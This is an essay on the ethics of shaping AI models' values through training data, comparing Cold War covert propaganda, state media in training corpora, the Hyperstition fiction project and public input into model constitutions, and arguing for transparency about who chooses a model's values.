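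Many newly independent countries complained instead that information flowed freely in only one direction. *Contesting Freedom of Information* (Cong, 2022) traces their campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order in the 1970s and early 1980s. Four Western news agencies dominated international news, even between poor countries. Sending a message from New Delhi to London cost much less than sending one to Kabul. Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's information minister, argued that "free flow" meant freedom for those who already controlled the media, and wanted the world to treat information as a social good instead of a commodity. The Bolivian scholar Luis Ramiro Beltrán called the existing system one-way, manipulative and undemocratic.

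In December 1984, the United States left UNESCO, the UN agency that hosted much of this debate. According to *The New World Information and Communication Order and International Human Rights Law*, one of the main reasons was that American officials believed the agency's staff supported the campaign.

The campaigners were right that equal rights to speak do not give people an equal chance of being heard. But their remedy was risky, because giving a nation more control of its media often meant giving its government more control. Cong reports a similar dispute today over "data sovereignty", which some liberals criticise as a cover for censorship and protectionism.

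### Five cases

| Campaign | Names its sponsor | Truthful | Audience can reply or leave | Rivals free to speak | Sponsor would accept others doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Free Europe, covert period | No | Mostly | Can switch off | Yes, as far as the station is concerned | No |
| Radio Free Europe, open period | Yes | Mostly | Can switch off | Yes, as far as the station is concerned | Largely |
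| Congress for Cultural Freedom | No | Mostly, except about its funding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese state media in training data | Sometimes in print, rarely in a model's answer | Selectively | Hardly | No | No |
| Hyperstition stories | Yes | Open about being fiction | Developers can, users can't easily | Yes | Yes for a dataset, doubtful for a flood |
| Developer's synthetic documents | Only if the developer publishes its methods | Depends on the documents | Users can switch models | Outside the model | Probably, if done openly |

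There were good reasons to run Radio Free Europe but only weak ones to hide its funding. Communist censors had already removed most rival voices, so the station gave listeners a second account of events, and they could turn it off. Schenone describes rules that required accuracy, although the Hungarian service broke them badly in 1956. But while the CIA was secretly funding the station, a fundraising drive called the Crusade for Freedom encouraged Americans to think their donations kept it on the air. The United States did not jam Radio Moscow's broadcasts to Americans, but it would not have accepted this kind of secrecy from the Soviet Union. Since 1938 it had required people working for foreign governments to register. Congress later funded Radio Free Europe openly, and a public board oversaw it from the 1970s, which answered most of the objection to secrecy.

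The Congress for Cultural Freedom is harder to defend, even though its magazines were often excellent and its writers usually meant what they wrote. Readers in London and Paris already had a free press, so the Congress could not claim that censorship had forced it to work in secret. Its supporters could answer, probably correctly, that left-wing intellectuals would have dismissed a magazine openly funded by the American government, but this means those readers would have thought the funding relevant. American officials also condemned the Soviet-backed World Peace Council for hiding behind intellectuals who looked independent, so they could hardly have accepted a general rule that allowed this practice.

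Chinese state media fail for a different reason. The government publishes its own version of events while suppressing replies, and it blocks many foreign websites that might try to influence its citizens in the same way. Commercial newspapers also run scripted articles as ordinary news. Yet Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been unintentional, so the government may not have set out to influence foreign chatbot users. The government is responsible for the censorship and the scripts, while the developers who collected the text without checking it share responsibility for what their models repeat. If Beijing began publishing text to influence foreign models, it would be responsible for that too.

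The Hyperstition project was unusually open. Silverbook announced the plan in public, invited readers to "lay our fingers 'pon the scale", and posted the novels for anyone to download. The choice of a symbol for the angelic beings came up in public comments on *Silicon Morality Plays*, a report on the project. The project presented its stories as fiction and did not silence anyone.

The difficult test for Hyperstition is whether it would be acceptable for every group with a cause to do the same, and the answer depends on how the stories reach developers. If every group scattered thousands of machine-written novels across the web, search would get worse and human writing would make up a shrinking share of what models learn from. Little harm would follow if each group instead posted a labelled collection and invited developers to use it. The original proposal was to flood the internet, which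 is much harder to defend than offering a labelled dataset.

A developer that trains a model on its own documents also controls everything else that goes into the model, which is a reason for concern even if the practice may look less troubling because the model is its own product. Critics can publish what they like, but their writing influences training only if the developer lets it. Users can move to a competitor, although they have few to choose from and can't inspect how most of them train their models. Anthropic has published its constitution and described the stories it trained on, so outsiders can at least argue about its choices. A developer that did the same thing secretly would fail on disclosure, and users' ability to leave would protect them less because they would not know that they might have a reason to.

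### Is writing for models ordinary free expression?

The simplest position is that anyone may write for future models, just as they may for future people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, urges people to publish because those who don't are "erasing" their facts, values and goals from future models. Gwern would pay to have a website included in training. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, publishes partly so that models will pass on his ideas to other readers, but he thinks writing to shape a model's personality is pointless.

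This argument is persuasive for an individual author. People who write honest essays have always hoped to influence strangers, and it would be odd if an essay became wrong because a machine might read it. The argument is less persuasive for a campaign that produces text faster than anyone could write or read it. Free speech protects people's ability to express their views, but five thousand generated novels can all repeat the same view. Developers therefore have a reason not to count them as five thousand separate opinions, though this isn't a reason to ban them.

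In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander distinguishes between teaching a model what one knows, persuading it of one's beliefs, and helping it simulate the author. He is sympathetic to such efforts, and his programme helped pay for the Hyperstition novels, but he finds the subject confusing and sometimes creepy.

Others see the web as a shared resource that campaigners can spoil. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard has described chatbots as learning from a "polluted information ecosystem" in which state-backed sites imitate real news, often mainly to influence AI. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) raises the same concern. On this view, flooding the web wrongs readers, who can no longer tell how many independent people hold an opinion, and other authors, whose work has less influence.

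Sadeghi's complaint is about false and disguised material, so it does not automatically apply to labelled fiction. The wider version also has to explain what share each author was entitled to before the flood of new material. The web was never a fair sample of human opinion, as the campaigners for a new information order could have pointed out, so Silverbook could say the novels correct an imbalance. In the essay *Machining Friction*, an educator who entered a writing contest run by the project welcomes hopeful stories as a counterweight to grim ones, but also wants to keep the shared imagination diverse and free of "dogma, and boring cliché". Mass production makes that harder, because thousands of stories with the same moral add very little variety.

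### Who authorised the developers?

Someone has to decide how a model behaves. Leaving the web as it is would also be a choice, since developers already filter the text and train the model to answer in particular ways. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people with power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should hold it. A company could give a model admirable values and still be unable to justify why it should be the one choosing them. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), similarly argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to install the one true morality.

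In two recent mistakes, a change inside one company altered what a very large number of people saw. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's admission that a software change had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic, and Google's decision to suspend Gemini's pictures of people after users complained of historical inaccuracies.

Authority to shape an AI's values has to come from people who can also withdraw it. Companies can argue that customers authorise them by choosing their products. This has some force when customers know what they are choosing and can easily go elsewhere, but it doesn't cover people who never chose the model, such as job applicants whose applications an employer sorts with it. A government's approval isn't enough either. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so developers there have a clear mandate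 from the state, but the citizens who use the chatbots have no real chance to vote the government out.

### Asking the public

One response is to let the public help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a study by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues. On a website called Polis, about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 short statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements that had broad support across the main groups of opinion, and turned them into a constitution for training a small model.

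The public's constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This shows that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public can settle hard moral questions, because the method set aside the questions that divided people most, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

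Sceptics can also object that a thousand Americans cannot speak for users in Nigeria or Indonesia, and that a majority may be wrong or careless about minorities. A broader sample and protected rights would help with those problems. Anthropic's control over the process is harder to fix, because the company chose the participants' task, edited their statements and decided what to do with the result. The project did have an effect, since Anthropic chose in 2024 to add one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

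Consultation gives the public influence, but it gives them authority only if the developer must act on the answer, or at least explain a refusal in public. The recommendations of Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion were not binding either, but they went to parliament and then, in 2018, to a binding referendum. No developer has given the public a binding decision of that kind.

### When the message loses its messenger

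Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A chatbot can repeat a sentence from a state newspaper as if it were neutral information, without naming the newspaper. Gossip also loses its sources, but a chatbot can spread such claims to many more people at once, and it sounds equally sure of everything it says.

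An example with invented numbers shows what a reader loses when a chatbot doesn't name its source. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about a minister is as likely to be true as false. An independent newspaper would print the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, so seeing it there should raise the reader's confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The claim suits a state newspaper, which would print it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. Seeing it there should raise the reader's confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If a chatbot learned the claim from the state newspaper and gives no source, a reader who trusts the chatbot as much as an independent newspaper will be 80% confident on evidence that supports only 53%.

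A chatbot that has searched the web can repair this fairly well by disclosing which page it used and who owns it, as Claude did when it attributed the capture of a Ukrainian village to the Russian Defence Ministry. The influence of training data is much harder to trace, because an answer may draw on thousands of documents. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in its models' training data that match an answer word for word. This is useful, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and the method requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret.

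Princeton SPIA reports that the researchers want companies to be more open about their training data. European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains from which they collected the most text. Such a summary would show heavy use of a government's own websites, but it would miss most of the copied propaganda in the *Nature* study because that text had spread to other sites. To disclose it, developers would have to search for the copied wording and report how much they found.

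Citations may not show where a model's values came from, because a trait such as patience, or reluctance to criticise governments, need not appear in any particular sentence. Users would learn more if the developer published which values it aimed for, who chose them, what material it added and who paid for that material. Few users would read this, but journalists and rival researchers would, and they could test whether the model behaves as described. Disclosure would not give users a say in the values, so it cannot replace authorisation.

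### Do good values excuse hidden means?

Keeping some details of a campaign secret is much easier to justify than hiding its sponsor or aim. The best case for secrecy is an emergency. If a few secret documents would stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, insisting on publishing them would be perverse. The wartime BBC had a similarly good reason to hide the meaning of its messages to Italian partisans, but it broadcast them under its own name.

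People who hide their aims also make themselves the only judges of whether those aims are good. Nearly everyone would approve of training a model not to blackmail people. People disagree much more about training it to give great weight to the interests of animals or possibly sentient machines, as some volunteers openly hope to do. A developer that secretly trained for either aim might feel equally sure it was right, and nobody outside could object.

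Secrecy is also less useful with models than with people. The CIA's role in *Encounter* had to be hidden because many readers would otherwise have discounted what they read. The effect of a story in a training corpus does not depend on the public's ignorance, and in the experiments on invented facts, changing which institutions the documents cited did not change what the model learned. Anthropic has publicly described its methods, and nothing suggests that this made them less effective. A future model might react badly to learning how its makers trained it, but it would probably react worse to learning that they had hidden this from it. Developers may have good reasons to withhold particular documents or test questions, but they have very little reason to conceal that they are shaping a model's values, which values they chose, or who asked them to.
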